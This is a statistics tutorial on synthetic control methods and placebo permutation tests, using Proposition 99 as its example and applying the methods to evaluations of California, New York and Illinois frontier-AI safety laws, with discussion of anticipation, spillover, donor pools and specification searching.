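# Permutation tests for synthetic controls when one government regulates AI

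## How synthetic control and its placebo test work

Synthetic control is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a policy that one jurisdiction adopted and others did not. The researcher takes a weighted average of the other jurisdictions, with weights chosen so that the average closely tracked the adopting jurisdiction before the policy began, and treats the later difference between the two as the policy's effect. Economists first used the method in the 2000s to study terrorism in the Basque Country and a Californian tobacco law. Evaluations of AI regulation face a similar problem. Italy banned ChatGPT for some weeks in 2023 while neighbouring countries left it available, and the European Union's AI Act came into force when few other governments had a comparable law. An evaluator estimating such a rule's effect on patents, investment or productivity cannot observe what would have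 happened in the same jurisdiction over the same months without the rule.

### The missing outcome

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes: in each period, a jurisdiction has one outcome that would occur under the rule and another that would occur without it. Write $Y_{it}(1)$ and $Y_{it}(0)$ for the two, where $i$ is the jurisdiction and $t$ the period. Let unit 1 be the treated unit, the one jurisdiction that adopted the rule. Units 2 to $N$ are the donors, comparison jurisdictions without the rule, and together they form the donor pool. If $T_0$ is the last period before the rule, the effect on the treated unit in a later period is

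$$\tau_{1t} = Y_{1t}(1) - Y_{1t}(0), \qquad t > T_0 .$$

The data show the treated jurisdiction's outcomes under the rule, but not what they would have been without it. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2025) treats the data as a matrix with a row for each jurisdiction and a column for each period. Every cell holds an outcome without the rule, except the few at the end of the treated jurisdiction's row, and the task is to estimate the missing outcomes for those cells. Estimating them requires no view about what the rule would have done in the donor jurisdictions. *A Design-Based Perspective on Synthetic Control Methods* (Bottmer, Imbens and colleagues, 2021) counts this as an advantage, because some events are hard to imagine happening anywhere else.

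The notation excludes anticipation (a response to the rule before its start date) and spillover (an effect of the rule on the donors), though both are common in practice.

### Choosing the weights

A single donor seldom resembles the treated unit well enough to stand in for it, but a mixture of donors may. The synthetic control is such a mixture:

$$\hat{Y}_{1t}(0) = \sum_{j=2}^{N} w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=2}^{N} w_j = 1 .$$

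In the simplest version the researcher picks the weights that minimise the squared mismatch before the rule,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_0} \Big( Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{N} w_j Y_{jt} \Big)^2 .$$

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2021) sets out the fuller version, which also matches other predictors of the outcome, such as income or prices, each with its own importance weight. Neither version uses outcomes from after the rule to choose the weights, so a researcher can fix and publish them before seeing any result. The gap is the difference $Y_{1t} - \hat{Y}_{1t}(0)$, and after the start date it is the estimate of the effect.

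Suppose, as an invented example, that a country produced 45 AI patents per million people before its rule, while two donors produced 40 and 60. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the donors reproduce the 45. If the donors later reach 44 and 72, the synthetic control is 51. If the country's actual figure is then 48, the gap is −3. Real applications are harder because one set of weights has to match a whole series.

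Why should a match before the rule tell us anything about the period after it? The usual argument supposes that outcomes without the rule follow a factor model,

$$Y_{it}(0) = \delta_t + \theta_t Z_i + \lambda_t \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it} .$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a shock common to all jurisdictions, $Z_i$ is a jurisdiction's observed characteristics, $\mu_i$ is its unobserved ones, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is temporary noise. The coefficients $\theta_t$ and $\lambda_t$ measure how much each characteristic matters in a given period. Because $\mu_i$ is unobserved, it can't be matched directly. But if a weighted average of untreated jurisdictions tracks the treated one's outcome over many periods while $\lambda_t$ keeps changing, the match is unlikely to be luck, and the average probably has about the same $\mu_i$.

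The argument weakens when the pre-rule series is short or noisy, or when the donor pool is large, because a close match can then come from fitting the noise. Abadie adds that a long series does not make up for a bad fit. Koo and Guo (2026) argue in *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* that even a good fit leaves room for error. When donors move closely together, quite different weights can fit the past equally well but imply different futures. The relationship between the treated unit and its donors may also change after the start date. In the Basque data, slightly altering the pre-treatment figures substantially changed which regions received weight.

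### Proposition 99

*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) uses what has become the standard example. In November 1988 California's voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking programmes. It took effect in January 1989. The outcome is annual cigarette sales per head from 1970 to 2000, which gives 19 years before the measure and 12 after it. The researchers dropped four states that started their own large tobacco programmes, seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia. That left 38 donor states, so $N = 39$.

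Five of the 38 donor states received weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). The mixture resembled California much more closely than the average donor state did.

| Before Proposition 99 | California | Synthetic California | Average of 38 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs per head, 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| Packs per head, 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
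| Packs per head, 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |
| Retail price per pack (cents) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |

The two series diverged after 1988. Over 1989–2000, California's sales averaged almost 20 packs per head below those of its synthetic version, a reduction of about a quarter, and by 2000 the gap had reached about 26 packs. These estimates depend on the comparison group. An earlier regression study compared California with the rest of the United States and estimated a reduction of about 14 packs by 1997, whereas Abadie and colleagues found 24. They attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts and Florida, which had passed similar laws but remained in the earlier study's comparison group.

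### When no mixture fits

Weights that are non-negative and sum to one can only produce values inside the donors' range. In the patent example, no mixture of 40 and 60 can give 70. With many periods and predictors, the treated unit must likewise lie in or near the convex hull of the donors, the set of all points their weighted averages can reach.

New Hampshire fails this condition in the tobacco data. It had the highest sales per head of any state in the pool in every year before 1989, so no weighted average of the other states could match it. Its mean squared gap before the measure was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Abadie and colleagues write that if California had fitted that badly, they would have attributed much of its later gap to lack of fit, and they advise against using the method in such cases. Evaluators of AI regulation should expect this problem, since a jurisdiction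 that regulates first may also be the largest market or the heaviest user in the sample.

A partial remedy is to match either changes or deviations from each unit's own average, instead of levels. This helps when the donors can reproduce the treated unit's movements but not its level. It can also magnify noise, and it doesn't help when the treated unit's growth differs from that of every donor.

### Why ordinary standard errors fail

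Given a gap, the researcher wants to know whether chance alone could have produced it. The usual procedure divides an estimate by its standard error. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, show why this breaks down with one treated unit, using a plain comparison of one unit with the average of the donors. The true variance of that difference is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{N-1},$$

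where $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the noise in the treated unit and $\sigma_0^2$ that in the donors. A regression fits the single treated observation perfectly. Its residual is zero, so the standard robust formula estimates $\sigma_1^2$ as zero too, and only the small second term survives. In simulations with 100 donors and equally noisy units, the true variance was about 99 times the average estimate. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. With five treated units the figure was still 15%. Extra donors are no cure, because they shrink only the term that was small already.

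Abadie and colleagues had raised a related objection. The standard errors in older case studies measured only sampling error, such as the error from surveying only some of a state's restaurants. Complete official statistics would reduce that error to zero, but the estimated effect would still be uncertain because we wouldn't know whether the treated unit would have followed the comparison group's path without the policy.

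### The placebo test

The researcher cannot tell from one treated unit's gap how much of it is noise, so the placebo test uses the donors to estimate the noise. The researcher pretends that each donor in turn adopted the rule on the same date, builds a synthetic control for it from all the other units, and records the gap. Because no donor had the rule, these gaps show how large the method's errors are when there is no effect. If the treated unit's gap is large compared with the donors' gaps, chance is a less convincing explanation for it.

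Some donors fit badly even before the start date, so the comparison usually uses the prediction-error ratio, which is the mean squared gap after the start date divided by the mean squared gap before it. California's ratio was about 130, and no donor state reached it. If the measure had been assigned at random to one of the 39 states, the probability of a ratio as large as California's would have been 1/39, or 2.6%.

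The sharp null hypothesis is that the rule changed no unit's outcome in any period. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and the size of a test is the probability of making that error. The nominal level is the Type I error rate the researcher aims for, usually 5%. A test is valid if its size does not exceed its nominal level.

Under the sharp null, which is stronger than "no effect on average", every outcome would have been the same whichever jurisdiction had adopted the rule. Each jurisdiction therefore has a fixed prediction-error ratio, and only the "treated" label is random. If every unit was equally likely to be treated, an assumption called uniform assignment, the treated unit has the largest ratio with probability $1/N$, ignoring ties. This result does not require a large sample, a normal distribution or a correct factor model. With fewer than 20 units, however,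 $1/N$ exceeds 5%. Lei and Sudijono proposed the leave-two-out test, which compares three units at a time, to address this problem.

Lei and Sudijono reran the placebo test for California and again obtained a p-value of 0.026. The result is less clear-cut in Hainmueller and Diamond's *Inference for Synthetic Control Estimators*, the current guide to the original authors' software, which reports that one or two of the 38 donor states have ratios as extreme as California's. One such state would raise the p-value from 1/39 (0.026) to 2/39 (0.051), just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

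In *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, Spruk (2026) reanalyzed the same data. He fitted the weights on 1970–1979 only, used 1980–1988 to measure how the gap was already drifting, and asked how sharply that drift would have to bend after 1988 for zero effect to be plausible. A very small bend was enough, and 34 of the 38 donor states had a larger one. This does not overturn the finding that California was unusual, but the size of the effect depends on the assumption that, without the measure, California's path would have been straighter than most other states' paths were.

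### Two sources of probability

A probability such as 1/39 requires a source of randomness, and statisticians use two. In design-based inference, the outcomes are fixed and the choice of treated unit is random. In model-based inference, the treated unit is fixed and the outcomes are random because they contain noise.

The design-based view suits data that cover every unit. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) gives the example of all counties in the United States, and a study of every EU member state would be similar, because neither is a sample from a wider population. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) calls the infinite population behind model-based inference "largely allegorical". But the design-based view is awkward in other cases, such as German reunification, a well-known application of synthetic control. Abadie asks of a French placebo, "France would reunify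 with whom?" Alvarez and colleagues find the model-based reading more natural there. In that reading, reunification is taken as given, and the many other influences on each economy could have turned out differently. With one treated unit, this requires assuming that the unit's noise resembles that of the donors or that of its own past.

The placebo argument above is design-based and relies on each unit being equally likely to be treated. Bottmer and colleagues show that the synthetic control estimator is generally biased even when a lottery picks the treated unit, because units in the middle of the range serve as comparisons more often than units at the edge. The bias was slight in their simulated experiment on wages in ten states, at −0.007 compared with a typical error of 0.051. The placebo test remains valid under the sharp null despite this bias, because its ranking depends only on which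 unit gets the treatment label.

If the treated unit was not chosen by lottery, this protection is not guaranteed. In one of Spruk's simulations, with 14 donors, ranges of plausible effects built from placebo gaps were meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time. They did so 93% of the time when the treated unit's growth resembled the donors', but 31% of the time when it grew 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the slowest donor.

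Which government passes a law is not random. California's cigarette sales, for example, had been falling since the late 1970s, and faster than the rest of the country's, before its voters approved Proposition 99. Abadie and colleagues called random assignment "a rather restrictive condition", and *Orthogonalized Synthetic Controls* (2025) describes it as unrealistic in most current applications. Bottmer and colleagues still defend it as a natural starting point, often after adjusting for observed differences between units. An evaluator who reports a placebo result for an AI rule therefore first has to establish whether a test justified by random assignment supports conclusions about a law that was not randomly assigned.

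## Choosing the rule, the start date, the outcome and the donors

Before running a test, an evaluator decides what counts as the rule, when it began, what to measure and which jurisdictions to compare. Any one of these decisions can determine the result. The examples here are three American state laws on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the first duties under New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois audit law begin in January 2027.

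### The obligation and the people it binds

"California regulated AI" is too vague to test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) binds companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law covers very few companies. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models had then crossed the computing threshold.

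A study of patents filed by Californian start-ups would therefore include almost no companies that the law binds. The law might still affect start-ups, for instance if investors took it as a sign of stricter rules to come. But that is a separate hypothesis, and a null result for start-ups would be no evidence about whether the large developers changed their behaviour.

The duty also has to cover the conduct being measured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026. The statute counts theft of a model or loss of control over it as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its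 developer. An evaluator who counted AI-driven intrusions before and after January 2026 could easily be counting events that no developer had to report.

The law may change little even for the companies and conduct it covers. California's legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, contains nearly the same finding. If the outcome is whether a developer has published a framework, the law could therefore change it for few of the major developers. An effect is more likely to appear among developers that had not yet published one, or in what the frameworks contain.

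Another difficulty is bundling, where several policies start together and the gap measures their combined effect. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counted more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that year. An earlier law, described in the digest at the head of SB 53, gave developers of generative AI until 1 January 2026 to publish documentation about their training data, and SB 53 took effect the same day. No choice of donors can separate the effects of two disclosure duties that start together in one state. SB 53 also includes a plan for a public computing cluster, which can begin only if the legislature appropriates money for it, so the statute combines a burden on developers with a possible subsidy for research.

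Later policies also confound the estimate in the post-period. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two further California laws on AI auditing and an executive order of 18 September 2026, in which the governor told agencies to speed up the audit laws and draft recommendations on mandatory verification. A study of SB 53 that runs into 2027 will also capture responses to these policies. The evaluator can end the study before September 2026, choose an outcome that only SB 53 affects, or describe the estimate as the combined effect of California's policies.

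### Proposal, adoption or application

Each law offers several possible start dates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature passed it | September 2025 | June 2025 | 29 May 2026 |
| Governor signed it | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (disclosure statement, whistleblowers); 1 January 2028 (frameworks, audits) |

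The New York start date and the main Illinois start dates come from the statutes and bill texts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the California start date, and its *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the split in Illinois. California's signing date comes from its chaptered statute. New York's signing dates come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The Illinois signing date comes from Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

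The date a bill was introduced is a poor proxy for the date of the proposal. Plural Policy's *SB 53* records that the California bill entered the Senate on 7 January 2025 and passed it on 28 May. But its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced the transparency duties for large developers only on 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Illinois bill dates from 24 January 2025 according to BillTrack50, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* later replaced everything after the enacting clause. In both states, an evaluator who used a bill tracker's introduction date would date the proposal to a text without the duties under study.

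New York's RAISE Act changed after it passed. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, report that the June 2025 version would have barred developers from deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a text close to California's. The start date also moved from the ninetieth day after enactment, which would have fallen in March 2026, to January 2027. Developers who prepared in the summer of 2025 were preparing for a stricter law than the final one.

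Preparation of this kind is anticipation, and it affects the prediction-error ratio directly. Let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared gap when the rule has no effect, and suppose the rule shifts the outcome by a constant $\tau$. Let $p$ be the share of pre-periods in which people had already responded, and $q$ the share of post-periods in which they had. If the weights stay the same and the noise is unrelated to the effect, then

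$$\text{prediction-error ratio} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 + q\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + p\,\tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau = 4$, the ratio is about 17 if nobody anticipates the rule and the response is immediate. If people had already responded in a quarter of the pre-periods, it falls to 3.4. A larger effect hardly helps, because the ratio cannot exceed $q/p$, which is 4 here. A start date that is too early does less damage. If the response fills only half of the post-period and none of the pre-period, the ratio is 9, and it still grows with the effect.

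Quarterly data on California from the start of 2023, with January 2026 as the start date, give 12 pre-periods. If developers began to respond when the transparency duties appeared in July 2025, two of the 12 are contaminated and the ratio cannot exceed 6. They may have begun earlier. The California State Assembly's analysis traces the bill to SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and to the working group he then convened, which published its final report in June 2025. If developers began to respond in autumn 2024, five of the 12 quarters are contaminated and the ratio cannot exceed 2.4, a level that a donor with a noisy series could pass by chance.

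The weights will also change, which adds to the bias. A synthetic control fitted on contaminated quarters partly reproduces the early response, so the later gap shrinks as well. The usual remedy is to backdate, which means ending the fitting period before the first credible signal and treating all later quarters as post-period. For SB 53, that means choosing between September 2024 and about June 2025. The earlier date protects better against anticipation, but it leaves fewer quarters for fitting and more time for unrelated events to affect the gap. The evaluator can also report separate average gaps for the periods between proposal and signature, between signature and application, and after application.

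Anticipation can also exaggerate an effect. A developer who wanted to avoid a transparency report could have released a model in December 2025 instead of January 2026. Releases would then rise just before the start date and fall just after it, and a shift of a few weeks would look like a lasting decline. Leaving out a few months on either side of the start date guards against this.

Companies may also doubt that a law will last. Phillips-Robins and Singer reported in February 2026 that two attempts in Congress to bar state AI regulation had failed the year before, and that President Trump had ordered a new effort in December. In November 2026 Moses wrote that a Justice Department task force was targeting California's laws. A developer who expects a federal override may put off costly changes, so most of the response to the law can come even after the application date.

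### An outcome that can differ between states

Suppose that the rule changes the outcome by $\tau$ in the treated unit and also by $s_j$ in donor $j$. Its contribution to the gap is then

$$\tau - \sum_{j=2}^{N} w_j s_j .$$

If the rule changes the outcome in every jurisdiction by the same amount, each $s_j$ equals $\tau$. Because the weights sum to one, the two terms cancel and the gap does not reflect the effect, however large $\tau$ is.

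That is a realistic prospect for the safety practices of a global developer. A company writes one risk framework, posts it on one website and tests a model once before releasing it everywhere. When a large market sets a strict rule, firms often find it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere than to run two versions of a product. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. The state AI laws encourage it. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to run the same systems in the three states and nationwide, so it calls the laws a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". Dougherty (2026) reports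 that lawmakers put the three states at roughly 40% of the American AI market.

These are lawyers' forecasts and a politicians' estimate, not measurements of the spillover. The forecasts are most convincing for documents and for anything a developer does while training a model. They are weaker for features a company can switch on or off by location, as the temporary loss of ChatGPT in Italy showed.

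Under complete spillover, the sharp null hypothesis is false because the law changed every unit's outcome. But the gaps between the units and their synthetic controls haven't changed, so the placebo test would reject the null no more often than if the law had done nothing. The evaluator should therefore expect a non-significant result whether the law succeeded or had no effect.

Spillover can also make a rule's effect look larger than it is. If a rule drives four jobs per 100,000 workers out of the treated state and the weighted donors gain one, the gap is −5, even though the treated state lost only four. The country as a whole may have lost fewer. Studies of investment, hiring and company formation are especially prone to this error, because capital and staff can move across state lines.

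Some outcomes are recorded only because of the law. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers, but a state without such a law has no office collecting them. Its count is zero whatever happens there, so the gap between California and its synthetic control would measure whether a state has a reporting channel. SB 53 also exempts these reports from California's public records act, so an outside evaluator couldn't obtain them.

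SB 53 binds people who act nationally or globally, while the outcomes that vary by state, such as start-up formation, mostly concern people it doesn't bind. Its whistleblower rules come closest to providing an outcome that varies by state and involves the people it binds. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, they are part of California's Labor Code, and employees work in identifiable places. An evaluator might compare states on how many such jobs developers advertise, or on surveys of whether the staff would report a danger, but neither measure would show whether models had become safer.

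### Building the donor pool by exclusion

The evaluator starts with every jurisdiction that has data and removes those that have a similar rule, are affected by the treated unit's rule, or differ too much from the treated unit in structure. These jurisdictions cannot approximate what would have happened in the treated unit without its rule. Keeping one by mistake shifts the gap by $-w_j s_j$. Its own placebo gap may also be large for reasons other than noise, which makes the treated unit look less unusual. The earlier regression study of Proposition 99 kept some donors of this kind.

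The count below is for SB 53 and a local outcome, such as advertised AI-safety jobs per 100,000 workers.

| Step | Removed | Donors left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states except California | – | 49 | Starting point |
| Enacted a similar law | New York, Illinois | 47 | Clear |
| Enacted another kind of AI law | Colorado, Texas, Utah | 44 | Judgement |
| Considered a similar bill | Michigan | 43 | Judgement |
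| Hosts large developers that the law may bind | Washington | 42 | Judgement |
| Under 5 million residents in the 2020 census | 25 states | 17 | Judgement |

An evaluator has to exclude New York and Illinois from the donors even though their duties had not begun in 2026, because developers were probably preparing for them. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) names Colorado, Texas and Utah among the states with consumer AI laws. Those laws bind different people, so an evaluator could defend keeping all three. Dropping Texas would be a serious loss because it is the only state near California's size. The article's list is not exhaustive, so a real study would have to check every legislature's record up to the end of the study's post-period and might lose more donors. Phillips-Robins and Singer report bills resembling SB 53 in Michigan and Utah, and even a bill that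 has not become law can cause anticipation. Washington is home to Microsoft and Amazon, so a California rule could directly change hiring there.

The population threshold removes more states than all the other steps combined, and the law does not require it. An evaluator could drop the threshold and let the fitting procedure give the small states little or no weight. Those states would still be in the placebo test, though, where their noisier series might produce extreme ratios, or poor fits that hide an effect.

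With 17 donors, $N$ is 18 and the smallest p-value the placebo test can give is 1/18, or 5.6%. Keeping Michigan and Washington would raise $N$ to 20 and lower that minimum to 5%. Two debatable decisions therefore determine whether the result can be significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator should make both before seeing the gaps, then show how the result changes when each is reversed.

The donor pool for the Illinois audit requirement is even smaller. Isolating the effect of audits requires donors that have a framework law but no audit duty, and in the United States only California and New York qualify, so $N$ is 3. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework duty also starts on the same day as the audits, 1 January 2028, so even this comparison can't separate their effects. And the companies audited for Illinois are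 the same ones that operate in the two donor states. The evaluator can know before collecting any data that a placebo test across states would be almost useless here.

### Specification searching

An evaluator who has settled the rule, start date, outcome and donors still has to choose which pre-period figures the weights should match. Trying several choices and reporting the one that gives a significant result is called specification searching. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) measured how much this could raise the Type I error rate.

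They generated 10,000 data sets with 20 units and no treatment effect, and ran the placebo test on each with seven common specifications. Five matched many pre-period outcomes: all of them, the first three quarters, the first half, the odd-numbered periods, or the even-numbered ones. The sixth matched only the pre-period mean, and the seventh only the first, middle and final values. Any single specification gave a false positive 5% of the time by construction. They counted how often at least one of the seven gave a false positive.

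| Setting | At least one false positive, 5% test | At least one, 10% test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 12 pre-periods, stable common shocks | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Simulated, 12 pre-periods, drifting common trends | 14.2% | 25.4% |
| Simulated, 400 pre-periods, drifting common trends | 14.5% | 25.5% |
| US state wages and employment, 12 pre-periods, good fits only | 13–26% | 21–41% |

Seven independent tests would give at least one false positive about 30% of the time, so the specifications overlap but are far from interchangeable. For the figures on real data, Ferman and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each outcome and sample. In each one, they drew 20 states at random from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, and pretended that one had adopted a policy.

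More data did not reduce the false positives while all seven specifications remained available. The mean-only and three-value versions were largely responsible, because they ignore most of the path that the synthetic control should follow. In the simulations, only one donor shared the treated unit's pattern, so it should have received all the weight. With 12 pre-periods and stable shocks, the mean-only version gave more than 80% of the weight to the wrong donors and the three-value version gave them more than 45%, while the others gave them 23–32%. Removing these two versions substantially reduced the false positives, especially in long series, but did not eliminate them in short ones. Removing two of the better specifications made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come merely from having fewer options.

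Requiring a good fit is not a reliable safeguard either. When the series shared a drifting trend, nearly every specification fitted well, so the requirement excluded little. When shocks were stable, a very strict requirement made the error rate worse because it applied to the treated unit but not to the donors. It selected cases in which the treated unit's pre-period gap happened to be close to zero, which inflates that unit's ratio.

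Smith (2015) used synthetic controls to study how major oil and gas discoveries affected national income. Ferman and colleagues reran the analysis with 14 specifications. For Equatorial Guinea, all 14 gave results significant at the 5% level. For Ecuador, all 14 fitted well but only two gave significant results, and Smith's own specification was not one of them. A less scrupulous researcher could have reported an effect for Ecuador by choosing one of those two.

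Reporting every specification is more honest, but a valid test also needs a rule for combining them. Rejecting when any one is significant brings back the inflated error rate. Rejecting only when all seven are significant produced false positives less than 1% of the time in the simulations, so this test would miss many real effects. Ferman and colleagues recommend averaging each unit's prediction-error ratio over the specifications and ranking the averages. With the well-fitting specifications, this gave p-values of 0.031 for Equatorial Guinea and 0.308 for Ecuador.

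Their rates cover only the choice of which figures to match. An evaluator of SB 53 can also try the four or five plausible start dates and make different judgements about which donors to count, so the true scope for error is probably larger. Dropping donors late is particularly tempting. In the tobacco study, if one donor state had a ratio as large as California's, excluding it would lower the p-value from 2/39 (0.051) to 1/38 (0.026).

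The evaluator should therefore write down the following before looking at any outcome after the start date:

- the section of the law under study, the people it binds, and the other policies that the estimate will include;
- the end of the fitting period, the start of the post-period, and the last date that counts;
- the outcome, its data source, and whether the analysis uses levels, rates or changes;
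- each donor exclusion, with its reason and the date on which the evaluator checked that state's laws;
- the figures to match, normally all pre-period outcomes, along with the software and the order of the data, since Ferman and colleagues cite evidence that both can alter the estimate;
- the test statistic, the significance level, and the rule for combining specifications if there are several.

Ferman and colleagues doubt that such plans are workable for most synthetic control studies, because the researcher can usually see the data from after the policy starts before registering a plan. This is already true of SB 53, where the best remaining protection is to publish the results for every defensible start date and donor pool. The duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun, so a plan registered before January 2027 would demonstrably predate the data from after they start.

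## Running the placebo test and reading its p-value

Once the evaluator has fixed the rule, the dates, the outcome and the donors, the placebo test takes four steps.

1. For each of the $N$ units, including the treated one, fit a synthetic control on the other $N-1$ units, using only data from before the start date.
2. Compute each unit's prediction-error ratio, $R_i$.
3. Rank the ratios from largest to smallest.
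4. Count the units whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's, and divide by $N$.

The result is the exact placebo p-value,

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{R_i \ge R_I\},$$

where $I$ is the treated unit and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum always includes the treated unit, so the p-value can never be zero.

In Hainmueller and Diamond's software, `generate_placebos()` does the refitting, which takes about a minute for California's 38 donors, and `mspe_test()` does the ranking. An easy check for any software is that the p-value should be $1/N$ when the treated unit ranks first. A program that returns 0 has left the treated unit out of the count. Hainmueller and Diamond call their p-value one-sided in the sense that only large ratios count as evidence. The test still treats a fall in the outcome the same as a rise, because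 the ratio squares the gaps.

### Why the p-value is valid

Under the sharp null hypothesis, the ratios $R_1, \dots, R_N$ are fixed numbers and only $I$ is random. Let $k_i$ be the number of units with a ratio of at least $R_i$. If there are no ties, $k_i$ takes each value from 1 to $N$ once. Since $p = k_I/N$, the test rejects at level $\alpha$ when $k_I \le N\alpha$, and exactly $\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor$ units satisfy that condition, where the brackets mean rounding down. Under uniform assignment each unit is the treated one with probability $1/N$, so

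$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor}{N} \le \alpha .$$

Ties can only make the p-values larger, so the test stays valid with them.

The proof requires ratios that do not depend on which unit adopted the rule, so the first step lets the treated unit serve as a comparison for the donors. If the evaluator excluded it, each donor would have $N-2$ comparison units and the treated unit would have $N-1$, and the ratios would change with the treatment label. Including the treated unit has a drawback when the rule has an effect, as the example below shows.

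### The 1/N floor

The p-value can only be $1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. Its smallest value depends on the number of units and nothing else.

| Units ($N$) | Smallest p-value | Size of a 5% test | Size of a 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 0.050 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 39 | 0.026 | 2.6% | 7.7% |

With fewer than 20 units, a 5% test never rejects, however large the effect. With exactly 20, it can reject if the evaluator's threshold is $p \le 0.05$ rather than $p < 0.05$. Adding units does not always bring the test's size closer to the nominal level. For example, the treated unit must rank first among 39 units to reject, but can rank second among 40.

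Changing the test statistic would not remove the floor. Lei and Sudijono prove this for every non-randomised test that keeps its Type I error rate below $\alpha$ for each possible set of outcomes. With the outcomes fixed, only the choice of which unit adopts the rule is random, so the probability of a false rejection is a multiple of $1/N$. If $\alpha$ is below $1/N$, that probability must be zero, so the test can never reject when the null is true. Any data that a real effect produces could also have arisen without one, so the test can't reject when there is an effect either. The leave-two-out test gets finer p-values by relaxing the requirement that the guarantee hold for each set of outcomes.

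In a 2007 working paper, Abadie and colleagues wrote that their methods produce "informative inference regardless of the number of available comparison units". A ranking of six jurisdictions may well be informative, but it cannot be significant at the 5% level. That requires at least 19 donors, and applied researchers often have fewer. Of the 31 applications that Lei and Sudijono surveyed, at least six had fewer than 19 donors, and five of those six used the placebo test. One of them, on the effects of a hurricane in Hawaii, had three donor counties, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.25.

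### An example with eight jurisdictions

Suppose jurisdiction A adopts an AI rule and seven others do not. The outcome is the number of advertised AI jobs per 100,000 workers, and all the figures are invented.

| Jurisdiction | Mean squared gap before | Mean squared gap after | Ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (treated) | 0.5 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 3 |
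| D | 2.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| E | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5 |
| F | 6.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| G | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8 |

A ranks first, with a ratio well over twice the next largest, and the p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. The p-value would be the same if A's ratio were 2,400 instead of 24.

Suppose a large AI company opens an office in B after the start date and raises B's later mean squared gap from 7.2 to 20. B's ratio becomes 25, A drops to second place, and the p-value doubles to 0.25. An evaluator who had chosen a 15% level in advance would have rejected the null before this change but not after it, even though nothing about A has changed. One unusual donor can change the test's result in this way when the pool is small.

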